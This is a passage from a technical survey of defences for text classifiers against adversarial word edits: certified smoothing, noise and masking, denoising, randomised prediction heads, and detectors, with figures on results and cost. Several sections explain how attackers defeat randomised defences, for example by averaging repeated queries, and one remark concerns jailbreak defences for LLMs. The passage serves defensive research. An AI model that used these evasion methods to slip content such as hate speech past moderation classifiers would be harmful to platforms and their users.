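SAFER's guarantee does not cover misspellings, inserted words, changes in word order or rewritten sentences. Ye and colleagues leave such edits to future work and suggest adding an "unknown word" token to every synonym list as a naive remedy.

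Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extend certification to four operations on words: substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. They describe each one as a change of word order, a change of word vectors or both, and choose random noise to suit it:

- For substitution, the noise favours close synonyms over distant ones, whereas SAFER treats all words on its list alike.
- For reordering, the program shuffles positions uniformly.
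- For insertion, it adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors, since an attacker could insert almost any word.
- For deletion, it randomly sets some words' vectors to zero.

The certificate for insertion can also be used for the other three operations. Zhang and colleagues cite one reordering attack that cut undefended BERT's accuracy by 15.4% on average over five datasets. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across AG News, Amazon and IMDB, using BERT and an older recurrent network.

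Each certificate covers edits only up to a maximum size, called the radius, so an attacker who makes larger changes escapes it. Zhang and colleagues also exclude misspellings, which they expect a spelling checker to catch, and rewritten sentences, though they think their theorems could extend to both. Neither method therefore gives a certificate for a hateful post that its author has completely reworded.

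### Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, alter the word vectors instead of the words. They take a word's vector and those of its synonyms and consider every weighted average of them, a region that mathematicians call the convex hull. For each copy, the program draws a random point from this region:

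ν(x) = Σ βⱼ xⱼ

The xⱼ are the vectors of the word and its synonyms, and the weights βⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The weights are drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly they are spread. A small α puts nearly all the weight on one word, much like a synonym swap, and a large α gives a result close to the average of all the vectors. For "film" with the synonyms "movie" and "picture", weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a vector near "film" that corresponds to no real word.

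Training uses the same sampling over a wider region that includes synonyms of synonyms. If the attacker has replaced "film" with "movie", the copies at test time come from the region around "movie", part of which may lie outside the region around "film". Training on the wider region prepares the model for those points. A gradient search similar to FreeLB's then shifts the mixing weights towards points where the loss is higher, and it can't leave the region because it changes only those weights.

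At test time the program classifies 16 copies and combines their confidence values with a rule called CBW-D, which Zhou and colleagues took from a defence for images. Each copy's answer gets the weight

w = Σ over c ≠ y of ( p(y) − p(c) )ʳ

where y is the copy's top label, p gives its confidence values and r is a constant that the engineer tunes. Copies with a clear winner count for more. Suppose three copies of a review lean "positive" with confidence 0.65 and a fourth says "negative" with 0.90. A majority vote gives "positive" by three to one, and so does a plain average, narrowly, at 51% to 49%. With r = 2 the three hesitant copies each have a weight of 0.3² = 0.09 and the confident one has 0.8² = 0.64, so the weighted average is 74% "negative". This works well if the attack leaves the model hesitant on most copies. It works badly if the attack produces a few copies that are confidently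 wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 texts per dataset against two attacks, a greedy synonym search called PWWS and a genetic algorithm. On IMDB, an undefended recurrent network fell from 89.8% clean accuracy to 0.2% under PWWS and 0.0% under the genetic attack. With the defence, its accuracy was 88.2% on clean text, 82.3% under PWWS and 77.2% under the genetic attack. On AG News, the defended network scored 90.9% under PWWS and 89.5% under the genetic attack. They tried BERT only on SNLI, the sentence-pair task, where the defence raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 19.9% to 61.6%. They report accuracy but no query counts.

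The method takes its synonyms from the work that introduced the genetic attack, so the defender and the attacker used nearly the same list. The 2021 benchmark showed that sharing a synonym list in this way inflates scores.

The ensemble contributes the least to Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble's results. With the settings that Zhou and colleagues used for their ablations, accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack was 75.4%. Classifying a single copy instead of 16 lowered it by 9.4 points, and lowered accuracy under PWWS by only 1.8. Under the genetic attack, leaving out the gradient search during training lowered accuracy by 34.6 points, and training on the narrower region lowered it by 45.0. They also tested a baseline that swaps words for random synonyms in training and at test time, then combines the answers. With this baseline, the recurrent network's accuracy on IMDB under the genetic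 attack was only 8.1%. Random swapping probably works better for SAFER because its synonym lists, built from chains of synonyms, are much longer.

### RSMI: noise in the layers and masks on the words

*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) introduces RSMI, which needs no synonym list. Its first component adds fresh Gaussian noise to the outputs of three or four of the model's layers on every pass, during both training and use. Two passes over the same text therefore give slightly different answers.

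Noise of this kind also has a guarantee. In the simplest case, with noise of standard deviation σ on the input vectors, the label cannot change while the input moves by less than

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b) )

Here p_a and p_b are the vote shares of the two leading labels, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.4 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is 0.51. Moon and colleagues prove a version for noise in several layers. But R is a distance between vectors, and replacing one word can move the vectors further than R. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that an edited text isn't guaranteed to stay within this radius, so the evidence that the defence works on text comes from experiments.

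The second component masks the words that an attacker has most likely changed. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's vector, using the model's own prediction as the label because the true one is unknown. It replaces a few of the words with the largest gradients, between two and four in the main experiments, with BERT's mask token. The model then classifies the text from the surrounding words. Moon and colleagues point out that one masked copy represents many synonym swaps, because BERT learned in pretraining which words could fill the gap.

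The program first classifies one masked version of the text five times, with different noise each time, and takes the majority label. If the majority is clear enough to pass a statistical test, the program returns that label. Otherwise it makes 50 new copies, masks a random selection of the influential words in each, and votes again. Moon and colleagues assume that edited texts produce disagreement more often than clean ones, so the second vote should be needed more often for edited texts.

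When they measured robustness, they averaged logits in the second stage so that the attacker could still see the confidence values. They ran the attacks with default settings and without the extra limits of the 2021 benchmark. The table gives BERT's results under TextFooler.

| Defence | AG News clean | Under attack | Queries | IMDB clean | Under attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 16.8% | 330 | 90.6% | 5.9% | 440 |
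| SAFER | 93.7% | 46.3% | 447 | 91.8% | 23.8% | 1,090 |
| Attacked texts added | 93.9% | 54.9% | 465 | 92.6% | 32.0% | 1,291 |
| RSMI | 92.7% | 63.2% | 503 | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1,651 |

The masks matter most on long texts. Removing them at test time cut accuracy under attack from 56.4% to 34.9% on IMDB, but only from 63.2% to 60.4% on AG News. Moon and colleagues left FreeLB++ out of the comparison, citing reported problems in reproducing it. They also left out BERT-Attack, which took about 2,000 times as long as TextFooler on their machines. RSMI can be part of a larger ensemble, as in ARDEL, which adjusts the weights of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT for each input.

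### DiffuseDef: averaging after the denoising

The methods above run the whole model on every copy. *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) runs the encoder (all of BERT below the final classification layer) only once and makes the copies from its output. It borrows from diffusion models, the image generators that learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time.

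They start from a classifier that already has adversarial training, either FreeLB++ or RSMI, and freeze its weights. Between the encoder and the classification layer they insert a denoiser, which is a single additional layer of the same type as BERT's own. To train it, the program takes the encoder's output h for a clean text, adds a random amount of Gaussian noise ε and asks the denoiser to predict that noise:

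h_t = √ᾱ_t · h + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The step number t runs up to 30 for AG News and 10 for IMDB, and ᾱ_t shrinks as t grows, so later steps have more noise. At test time the program works as follows:

1. It encodes the text once to get h.
2. It makes ten copies of h and adds one step's worth of noise to each. With their settings this noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01.
3. It runs the denoiser on each copy five times. Each time it subtracts a scaled share of the noise that the denoiser predicts.
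4. It averages the ten results and passes the average to the classification layer.

DiffuseDef adds one step of noise and removes five because it treats the attacker's disturbance as noise already present. Li, Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a news item about an apology by Manchester United. Changing "United" to "Nations" changed the classifier's label from sports to world news. The label returned to sports after three denoising steps, and after five, a word predictor attached to the hidden values filled the position with "united". An attacker's edit is not random noise, however, and there is no proof that the denoiser will remove it. For FreeLB++, denoising reduced the average distance between the hidden values of clean and attacked texts only from 12.5 to 10.7.

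The measured gains are much larger than that. The attacks stayed within the limits set by the 2021 benchmark. The figures in the table are for BERT under TextFooler, averaged over five random seeds.

| Defence | AG News clean | Under attack | Queries | IMDB clean | Under attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 10.2% | 348 | 93.3% | 7.7% | 540 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.0% | 54.7% | 426 | 94.3% | 44.2% | 784 |
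| RSMI | 94.3% | 52.6% | 680 | 90.9% | 60.0% | 2,840 |
| DiffuseDef on FreeLB++ | 94.8% | 84.5% | 877 | 94.4% | 82.1% | 3,174 |

The scores under TextBugger and BERT-Attack were similar, between 83.0% and 86.0% on these two datasets. On QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy under the three attacks was between 64.4% and 66.7%, with 485 to 587 queries.

Neither averaging nor denoising achieves much alone. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler was 57.1% with only averaging, hardly better than FreeLB++, and 64.2% with only denoising. Using an ordinary BERT as the base instead of FreeLB++ lowered accuracy by only about four points, so the computationally heavy adversarial training may not be necessary.

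White-box attacks did more damage. On IMDB, accuracy was 50.3% under one such attack and 28.2% under another. FreeLB++ alone kept 15.5% and 3.4%.

### What the copies cost

BERT needs about 46 billion arithmetic operations to classify a text of 256 word pieces. Li, Zhou and colleagues calculate that SAFER and RanMASK, the method that hides random words, need 459 billion with ten copies, which is ten full passes through BERT. DiffuseDef needs 267 billion with ten copies and five denoising steps, and 96 billion, about two passes, with one step. The number of steps made little difference to robustness once the researchers averaged ten copies.

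Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble uses 16 passes. RSMI needs one forward and one backward pass to find the influential words, then five passes for the first vote and another 50 if that vote is unclear. Li, Zhou and colleagues report 92 billion operations for RSMI, which includes computing the gradient but not the votes.

Certificates take far more computation, with SAFER's using 5,000 passes per text. Methods that vote over random subsets of a text's words can use more than 1,000 passes per input, according to *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026), a paper on explaining such votes. Developers now apply the same method to large language models, where each pass takes much more computation, to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The votes can also show which words drove the decision. For each word, the program counts how often the copies that contain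 it voted for the winning label. Wang and Jia found that this adds about 0.03 seconds.

### Robustness that comes from noise

As with PuRe, some of the measured robustness may come only from noisy confidence values that mislead the attacker's search. Moon and colleagues tested this on a simpler defence that masks two random words per copy. The attack succeeded against 76.6% of texts with one copy and 96.3% with 50, because averaging smoothed the confidence values and made the search easier. They conclude that random masking mostly hides the model's weaknesses. When the masked words were chosen by gradient, without any randomness, the attack succeeded against 83.1% of texts, so gradient masking does provide some protection without the noise.

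RSMI also benefits from hiding confidence values from the attacker. When Moon and colleagues counted votes instead of averaging logits, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 63.2% to 85.4% on AG News.

Randomness also makes a single attack result unreliable. Moon and colleagues took texts that had fooled RSMI and classified them again 1,000 times. In each run the model labelled most of them correctly. The attack program stops at the first wrong answer, so many of its successes were due to chance. A platform that checks each post only once is still vulnerable, because one wrong answer is enough to let the post through.

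Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute part of DiffuseDef's high query counts to the same uncertainty, and warn that someone may design an attack specifically for their method. Averaging repeated queries, the untested countermeasure to PuRe, could also work against DiffuseDef and against SHIELD, whose prediction heads are weighted partly at random. With ten repeats, the 877 queries per AG News item would become nearly 9,000, which is hard to run against a rate-limited service but easy for an attacker who has a copy of the model.

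## SHIELD: prediction heads weighted by input and by chance

An ensemble of five BERT models has more than half a billion weights, and a defender must train all five and run them on every input. *SHIELD* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) keeps one trained classifier and turns only its last layer into an ensemble of five small prediction heads, which share all the layers below. A weighting model sets each head's share of the decision according to the input, and a random draw changes the shares with every query. This adds 8.3% to the number of weights in BERT and needs no extra training data. In use, it is about three times as fast as an ensemble of five complete models.

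### The weights and the draw

The program freezes the trained model up to its last layer. For a given text, the frozen part produces a feature vector h, and each head j turns h into its own logits zⱼ, one per label. A plain average of the heads would achieve little, because heads that learn from the same features and the same signal end up as near copies of each other. SHIELD combines them in three steps:

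w = Wᵀ(z₁, …, z_K, h) + b

α = softmax( (w + g) / τ )

z = (1/K) Σⱼ αⱼ wⱼ zⱼ

The weighting model, with trained parameters W and b, takes all the logits and the features and gives each of the K heads a weight wⱼ. The vector g is random noise, drawn again for every query. Each of its values is −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1, and follows the Gumbel distribution. The temperature τ controls how sharply α favours one head. At a low temperature, α might be 0.94, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02 for four heads, so the first head almost entirely determines the prediction. This sampling method is called Gumbel-Softmax, and it allows ordinary gradient training.

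Suppose a version with four heads classifies a scathing film review. The table gives each head's weight and its margin, which is its logit for "negative" minus its logit for "positive". The last two columns give α at τ = 1 for two queries with the same text, the first with g = (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1) and the second with g = (−0.5, 1.1, 0.2, 0.6).

| Head | Weight w | Margin | α, first query | α, second query |
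|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The combined margin in the first query is (0.56 × 2.0 × 4 + 0.23 × 1.6 × 1 + 0.14 × 0.4 × 1 − 0.07 × 0.1 × 1) / 4, or about 1.2, which gives 77% confidence in "negative". The second query gives 66% for the same text. At τ = 0.1, the two confidences would be 88% and 60%.

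### Why this misleads a search

Le and colleagues examined 14 black-box attacks published between 2018 and 2020. Thirteen of them search step by step, comparing the model's scores for different edited texts, which relies on the model staying the same between queries. If the attacker deletes "the" from the review and the confidence falls from 77% to 66%, "the" looks like an important word, even though the random draw of weights caused the whole drop. Le and colleagues give the example of a short text in which the best edit is to misspell "dirty" as "dirrty". When the weights change between queries, the attacker instead changes "people" to "pe0ple", which does less harm. Misleading the attacker about which words are important is useful because TextFooler achieves little when it chooses words at random.

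Random weights can change the label only if the heads disagree. If all heads gave the same logits, the sum would be those logits times one random number, which changes the confidence but, as long as the number is positive, not the answer. (*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) shows that researchers are still pursuing this simpler idea for neural networks in general.)

To make the heads differ, SHIELD chooses a design for each one, with one, two or three hidden layers. During training, each head is a blend of the three designs, and the program adjusts the shares of the blend. The finished head keeps the design with the largest share. The objective for the shares is the ordinary loss plus

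γ Σ [ cos(∇Jₙ, ∇Jₘ) − ‖∇Jₙ − ∇Jₘ‖² ], summed over all pairs of heads

with γ = 0.5. Here ∇Jₙ is the gradient of head n's loss with respect to the word vectors. Minimising the sum turns the heads' gradients in different directions and moves them apart. It resembles the Gradient Alignment Loss, and it works for BERT because all the heads share one tokenizer and one set of word vectors.

The program alternates between two steps. It adjusts the heads and the weighting model on the training set to reduce the ordinary loss, then adjusts the shares on the validation set with the diversity term included. The diversity term therefore directly affects only the choice among three designs, not the heads' weights.

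This is a mild form of diversity, and the shared encoder limits it further. If an edit moves the feature vector h to where the features of positive reviews usually lie, all five heads receive the same misleading vector. Members with separate encoders might still disagree about the text, but SHIELD's heads receive no other information about it.

### Results against 14 attacks

Le and colleagues tested SHIELD on film reviews, clickbait headlines and tweets that are hateful, offensive or neither. They patched a recurrent network, a convolutional network, BERT and RoBERTa, then reran every attack against each patched model. The table shows accuracy under attack before and after the patch, averaged over the 14 attacks.

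| Model | Film reviews | Hate speech | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 22% → 34% | 37% → 52% | 62% → 80% |
| Convolutional | 20% → 33% | 26% → 40% | 65% → 75% |
| BERT | 27% → 36% | 41% → 51% | 65% → 88% |
| RoBERTa | 27% → 46% | 40% → 49% | 68% → 90% |

For clean text, the paper reports the F1 score, which combines the share of a label's predictions that are right with the share of its true cases that the model finds, averaged over the labels. With SHIELD, BERT's score rose from 0.84 to 0.86 on film reviews, stayed at 0.90 on hate speech and fell from 1.00 to 0.99 on clickbait. The largest loss for any model was 0.02.

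The averages include weak attacks such as Checklist, which left undefended BERT at 84% accuracy on film reviews. Under TextFooler, the patch raised BERT's accuracy from 8% to 26% on film reviews, from 25% to 42% on hate speech and from 44% to 92% on clickbait.

One of the 14 attacks, SCPNA, paraphrases the text with fixed sentence templates instead of searching, so misleading scores should not hinder it much. Across BERT and RoBERTa on the three datasets, the patch raised accuracy under SCPNA by only about 2 points on average, compared with about 15 points over all 14 attacks. This supports Le and colleagues' explanation. It also means that the patched model is mainly harder to search, and hardly better at labelling edited texts.

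They compared SHIELD with six other defences under TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug, which misspells words:

- an ordinary ensemble of five models
- Diversity Training
- Adaptive Diversity Promoting
- Mixup, which trains on blends of two texts' vectors
- an early form of adversarial training
- a spelling corrector

Averaged over the three attacks and three datasets, BERT's accuracy under attack was 31% undefended, 45% with adversarial training and 58% with SHIELD. The corresponding figures for RoBERTa were 21%, 44% and 62%. An ordinary ensemble of five recurrent networks scored 24%, below the 27% of a single one, as expected when members that fail on most attacks vote. With the same type of network, Diversity Training reached 36% and SHIELD 54%.

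Le and colleagues could not fit several BERT models into their graphics card's memory, so they compared SHIELD with complete ensembles only for the two small networks. Whether five heads on one BERT do better than five separate BERTs remains untested. The comparison also favours SHIELD a little, because they chose its temperature for each dataset using validation results under TextFooler and DeepWordBug, two of the three attacks in the comparison.

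Their ablation separates the random weights from the differing heads. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler.

| Version | Film reviews | Hate speech | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6% | 10% | 37% |
| Random weights only | 13% | 13% | 57% |
| Different heads only | 7% | 22% | 80% |
| Both | 39% | 37% | 93% |

On film reviews, neither the different heads nor the random weighting helps much alone, which is consistent with random weighting needing heads that disagree. On clickbait, the different heads provide most of the gain without any randomness.

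### Noise in the hidden values and in the attention

Later defences mislead the attacker's search in the same way but need no extra heads. AdvFooler, introduced in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), adds Gaussian noise with variance ν to the hidden values at every layer, drawn afresh for each query. It needs no training. The defender raises ν until clean accuracy has dropped by a chosen amount, about one point in the paper's tests. Noise works best on the vector of BERT's start-of-text marker. On IMDB, accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 49.1% with noise there and 30.2% with noise on every word piece.

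They kept to the limits of the 2021 benchmark. On AG News, AdvFooler raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 36.8% to 50.1%, and the attack needed 701 queries per text instead of 317. On IMDB accuracy rose from 11.9% to 49.1%, close to SAFER's 50.5%. Classifying the IMDB test set took 77 seconds, compared with 75 for plain BERT and 1,772 for SAFER. The noise also helps models that already have adversarial training, lifting FreeLB from 49.9% to 63.2% on AG News. (The undefended BERT's 36.8% is almost double what the 2021 benchmark measured, so these figures are comparable only with each other.)

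Shen, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention*, randomise the attention step, which sets how much each word piece draws on every other in each layer. They found that adversarial edits pull attention towards irrelevant pieces. When they gave a fine-tuned BERT the attention values of the original text, it labelled about 88% of the adversarial texts correctly. Their defence adds up the attention that each piece receives in a layer, then sets it to zero for the pieces that receive most. The number of pieces affected is chosen at random for every layer and every query, between 10% and 20% of the text's length.

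The table shows results for a large BERT attacked with TextFooler on Amazon reviews. Dropout sets 10% of the hidden values to zero at random, which engineers normally do only in training. The column "same texts again" gives the share of successful adversarial texts that fooled the model a second time. For the last two columns, Shen and colleagues made the texts by attacking a copy of the model without randomness, then tested them on the defended model.

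| Defence | Success rate in search | Queries | Same texts again | From plain copy, one try | From plain copy, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 379 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dynamic attention | 52.9% | 651 | 24.8% | 33.5% | 47.5% |
| Dropout | 45.2% | 745 | 26.3% | 46.6% | 93.2% |
| Both | 50.9% | 656 | 12.9% | 31.7% | 55.7% |

Dynamic attention did not make the search less successful here, but on Enron, a collection of spam and ordinary emails, the success rate fell from 44.0% to 16.0%. As with RSMI, many of the successes were due to chance, and three quarters of the texts the search found failed on a second try.

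The ten tries show how much of a defence's protection is luck. If each try had an independent 33.5% chance of success, ten tries would succeed 98% of the time. Against dynamic attention they succeeded only 47.5% of the time, so it would label most of the texts it got right once correctly every time. Dropout was less stable, and an attacker who kept trying could nearly always defeat it. On a dataset of toxic tweets, however, ten tries succeeded against dynamic attention 81.5% of the time.

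*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) describes a related defence against jailbreaks of models that write text. It adds noise to the word vectors of several copies of a prompt and combines the model's outputs, so it does not need the second language model that many such defences require.

### Averaging the randomness away

Besides resubmitting a finished text, an attacker can send every candidate several times during the search and compare the averages. Le and colleagues argue that this would gain nothing against SHIELD, because the same text always goes to the same expert head, and the noise preserves the heads' ranking if τ is small enough. The formula does not support the second claim. The noise is added before the division by τ, and dividing by τ never changes which number is largest. At any temperature, head j therefore ranks first with probability exp(wⱼ) / Σ exp(w).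 In the example with four heads, the head with the largest weight before noise would rank first in only about half of the queries.

The ranking stays the same when the weights differ by much more than the noise, but then the model hardly changes from one query to the next. The attacker gets accurate scores from a nearly fixed function of the text, though perhaps an uneven one. So either SHIELD's noise is large enough to mislead a search and averaging can reduce it, or there is little noise.

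The cost of averaging follows from basic statistics. If a score varies by a standard deviation σ from query to query, and the attacker sends two candidates n times each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

σ × √(2/n)

Shen and colleagues sent each text 100 times to their large BERT with dynamic attention, and the confidence varied by 0.10 on adversarial texts and 0.027 on clean ones. If σ = 0.1 and two candidates' true scores differ by 0.02, an attacker who queries each candidate once picks the better one 56% of the time, because the standard error of the difference is 0.14. With 200 queries each, the standard error falls to 0.01 and the attacker picks correctly about 98% of the time. The table gives the number of queries per candidate needed for the same reliability.

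| True difference | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 32 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 800 | 59 |

An attacker will rarely need the larger numbers of queries, because candidates that differ by 0.01 are almost equally good and choosing the wrong one barely weakens the attack. A sensible attacker would send every candidate a few times, drop the clearly poor ones and use the remaining queries on the rest.

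Standard tests leave little room for repeating queries. When Hoang and colleagues attacked an undefended BERT, TextFooler sent 317 queries per AG News item, and sending each one eight times would exceed the 2021 benchmark's cap of about 2,200. Li, Xu and colleagues set that cap because they consider very large numbers of queries unfair to defenders, since almost no model stays accurate under them. The cap also prevents the benchmark from testing a randomised defence against the attacker best suited to defeating it.

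The effect of averaging repeated queries depends on the defence. Hoang and colleagues prove that, for small noise, a word's importance score under AdvFooler follows a bell curve centred on the score the undefended model would give. A single query therefore misleads the attacker, but they acknowledge that the average of many would be close to the undefended score and that they did not test an attacker who repeats queries. For SHIELD, averaging would leave a fixed mixture of heads. The ablation with different heads and no random weights gives a rough idea of that mixture's strength, with 80% accuracy under TextFooler on clickbait but only 7% on film reviews. Shen and colleagues did test attacks that account for their defence, but these tried to shape the attention values and did not average scores.

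Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, did test averaging, but on a different defence, which replaces a quarter of the words in suspicious texts with random synonyms before classifying them. Their attacker made five randomly altered copies of each candidate text, sent them all to the classifier and averaged the scores. This lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 66.2% to 60.1% on film reviews, from 89.2% to 87.3% on IMDB and from 68.1% to 63.4% on MNLI. With BERT-Attack, the largest drop was 7.4 percentage points.

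They explain the small effect by a difference between images and text. In images, averaging recovers the gradient, which the attacker can follow to a better adversarial image. An attack on text can only try words from a finite list, so averaging only helps it discard edits that worked by luck, and few edits may work reliably. That may well be right for synonym swaps, since the average over many reworded copies is a smoothed model like SAFER's, which can be more robust than a single pass. The argument applies less well to AdvFooler, whose average is close to the undefended model. Five copies are also a small sample. With σ = 0.1, they would leave a standard error of 0.06, three times a true difference of 0.02.

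Other randomised defences have had no comparable test. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published adaptive attack on DiffuseDef or MaskPure, a similar text defence. Researchers have, however, broken related image defences by computing gradients through the denoising.

A defender can stop an attacker from averaging the answers to repeated copies of one query by computing the noise from the text, so that identical queries always get identical answers. The attacker could then change a comma or add a harmless word and average over these near copies instead. To stop that, the defender would have to recognise near copies as the same query or limit how many similar texts one user may send.

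## Detecting adversarial inputs: word-frequency checks and anomaly detectors

The defences described so far treat every text alike. A detector adds a step that judges whether an input has been adversarially edited, so the defender can send unflagged texts to the ordinary classifier and handle flagged ones differently. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of unedited texts that it flags. Making the detector more sensitive raises both rates.

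### Swapping rare words for common ones

Attacks that swap synonyms tend to replace common words with rare ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* by counting how often each word occurs in the classifier's training data. When the PWWS attack ran against RoBERTa on IMDB, the words it removed had a mean log frequency of 6.9 (about 1,000 occurrences), and their replacements averaged 4.4 (about 80). The gap was wider for synonyms picked at random, at 7.6 against 3.4. The rarity therefore seems to come mostly from the synonym lists, where a common word has many uncommon neighbours, so it does not in itself indicate hostile intent.

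Their detector, frequency-guided word substitution, undoes such swaps and watches what happens to the prediction:

1. It marks every word whose log frequency φ(x) is below a threshold δ.
2. For each marked word it collects synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and the nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors. It puts in the most frequent candidate if that is more frequent than the word itself.
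3. It classifies the original text X and the new text X′, and compares the confidence that each gives to y, the label predicted for X.
4. It raises an alarm if f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ.

In one example, RoBERTa labelled the phrase "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the label became negative with 56.3% confidence. The detector restored both original words, and confidence in "negative" fell to about 0.1%. Because of this 56-point drop, the detector flags the input for any threshold γ below 0.56.

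Mozes and colleagues tuned δ on a simple synonym attack from the paper that introduced PWWS, and chose γ so that at most 10% of unedited validation texts were flagged. On the test texts, the false-alarm rate was 9.3% for IMDB and 11.4% for SST-2. The table shows the results for RoBERTa, with the accuracy after the substitutions in the last column. The substitutions used to detect an attack also partly repair its damage.

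| Data and attack | Detected | Accuracy under attack | After substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, PWWS | 76.4% | 41.0% | 75.4% |
| IMDB, genetic | 81.5% | 47.7% | 80.6% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 65.6% | 57.4% | 78.2% |
| SST-2, genetic | 57.0% | 40.8% | 61.7% |

If the attacker uses only words that occur more often than δ, step 2 leaves them unchanged, so X′ keeps the attacker's edits and the confidence hardly changes. Mozes and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In preliminary experiments, they allowed the attacks only synonyms as common as the originals, which made the attacks much weaker because few candidates remained. They give no figures and leave the question open. Their method also ignores misspellings, which they did not set out to detect.

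### Measuring how typical a text is

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, look at the whole text, and at where it lands inside the classifier. They take the 768-number vector z that BERT or RoBERTa passes to its classification layer and measure how typical it is of training texts with the predicted label k. To do so they fit a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions, to each label's training texts. With mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the score is

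−½ (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

This is 0 at the centre of the cluster and becomes more negative further out. A text with a low score raises an alarm.

The method works poorly when fitted naively. Some of the 768 directions have almost no variance, so inverting Σ magnifies tiny errors, and a few outlying texts can skew the mean and covariance. Yoo and colleagues therefore compress the vectors to 100 dimensions with kernel PCA, a non-linear way of keeping the directions that vary most, and estimate μ and Σ from the most compact subset of the training texts. Fitting takes about 25 seconds and needs no adversarial examples.

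They compared this density method with the frequency check at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%, and the table gives the detection rates for BERT. BAE, like BERT-Attack, uses BERT to generate the replacements. The last column covers the version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues tightened until judges agreed that its edits kept the meaning. That version produced too few successful attacks on SST-2 to test.

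| Data | Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Strict TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Frequency | 84.6% | 88.2% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| IMDB | Density | 96.6% | 87.8% | 93.8% | 98.8% |
| AG News | Frequency | 82.4% | 91.0% | 64.3% | 63.8% |
| AG News | Density | 95.8% | 88.7% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| SST-2 | Frequency | 60.8% | 79.9% | 34.7% | – |
| SST-2 | Density | 66.1% | 54.3% | 48.0% | – |

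The frequency check is less effective against the subtler attacks, as expected from its design, even though it was tuned on a validation set of each attack. The density method keeps its detection rate on the longer texts. Neither does well on SST-2, where half the texts have 16 words or fewer.

Most attacks stop as soon as the label flips. The text then lies just across the decision boundary, in a sparse region between the clusters, which may be why density-based detection catches it. Yoo and colleagues tested this by letting TextFooler continue until the classifier was more than 90% confident in the wrong label. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random adversarial text looks more suspicious than a random clean one. For BERT on IMDB, the density detector's AUC fell from 97.7% to 94.7%, and adjusting the classifier with 80 previously detected texts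 raised it to 95.6%. The frequency check improved slightly because the longer attack changes more words.

An attacker with full access to the model could target the detector's score directly. When Yoo and colleagues approximated such an attacker, the resulting texts evaded the density method but had more grammatical errors and changed the original meaning more. They argue that people or another kind of detector would catch these texts. That is plausible for text, though attackers have broken combined detectors in image recognition.

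### A classifier trained to spot attacks

The most direct approach is to train a second classifier on examples of attacks. The general anomaly detector of Wang, Bao and colleagues is a base-size BERT with two labels, adversarial and normal. They trained it on texts from four datasets and on adversarial versions of those texts made with four attacks: DeepWordBug for misspellings, TextFooler and BERT-Attack for word swaps, and SCPN for paraphrases of whole sentences. Its confidence in the adversarial label is called the "degree of anomaly", and a value above 0.5 raises an alarm.

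To test whether the detector generalised, they added three attacks it had not been trained on: TextBugger, the genetic attack and a sentence attack based on a generative adversarial network (GAN). They report precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall R, the detection rate. Because each test used 500 adversarial and 500 normal texts, the false-alarm rate is R(1 − P)/P. The table gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

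| Attack | SST-2 | IMDB | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 98.4% / 3.5% | 93.9% / 1.7% | 97.8% / 13.3% |
| TextFooler | 89.6% / 8.8% | 83.2% / 3.0% | 88.0% / 13.4% |
| BERT-Attack | 83.6% / 4.9% | 86.7% / 3.4% | 87.6% / 13.4% |
| SCPN | 98.3% / 8.3% | – | 93.6% / 13.7% |
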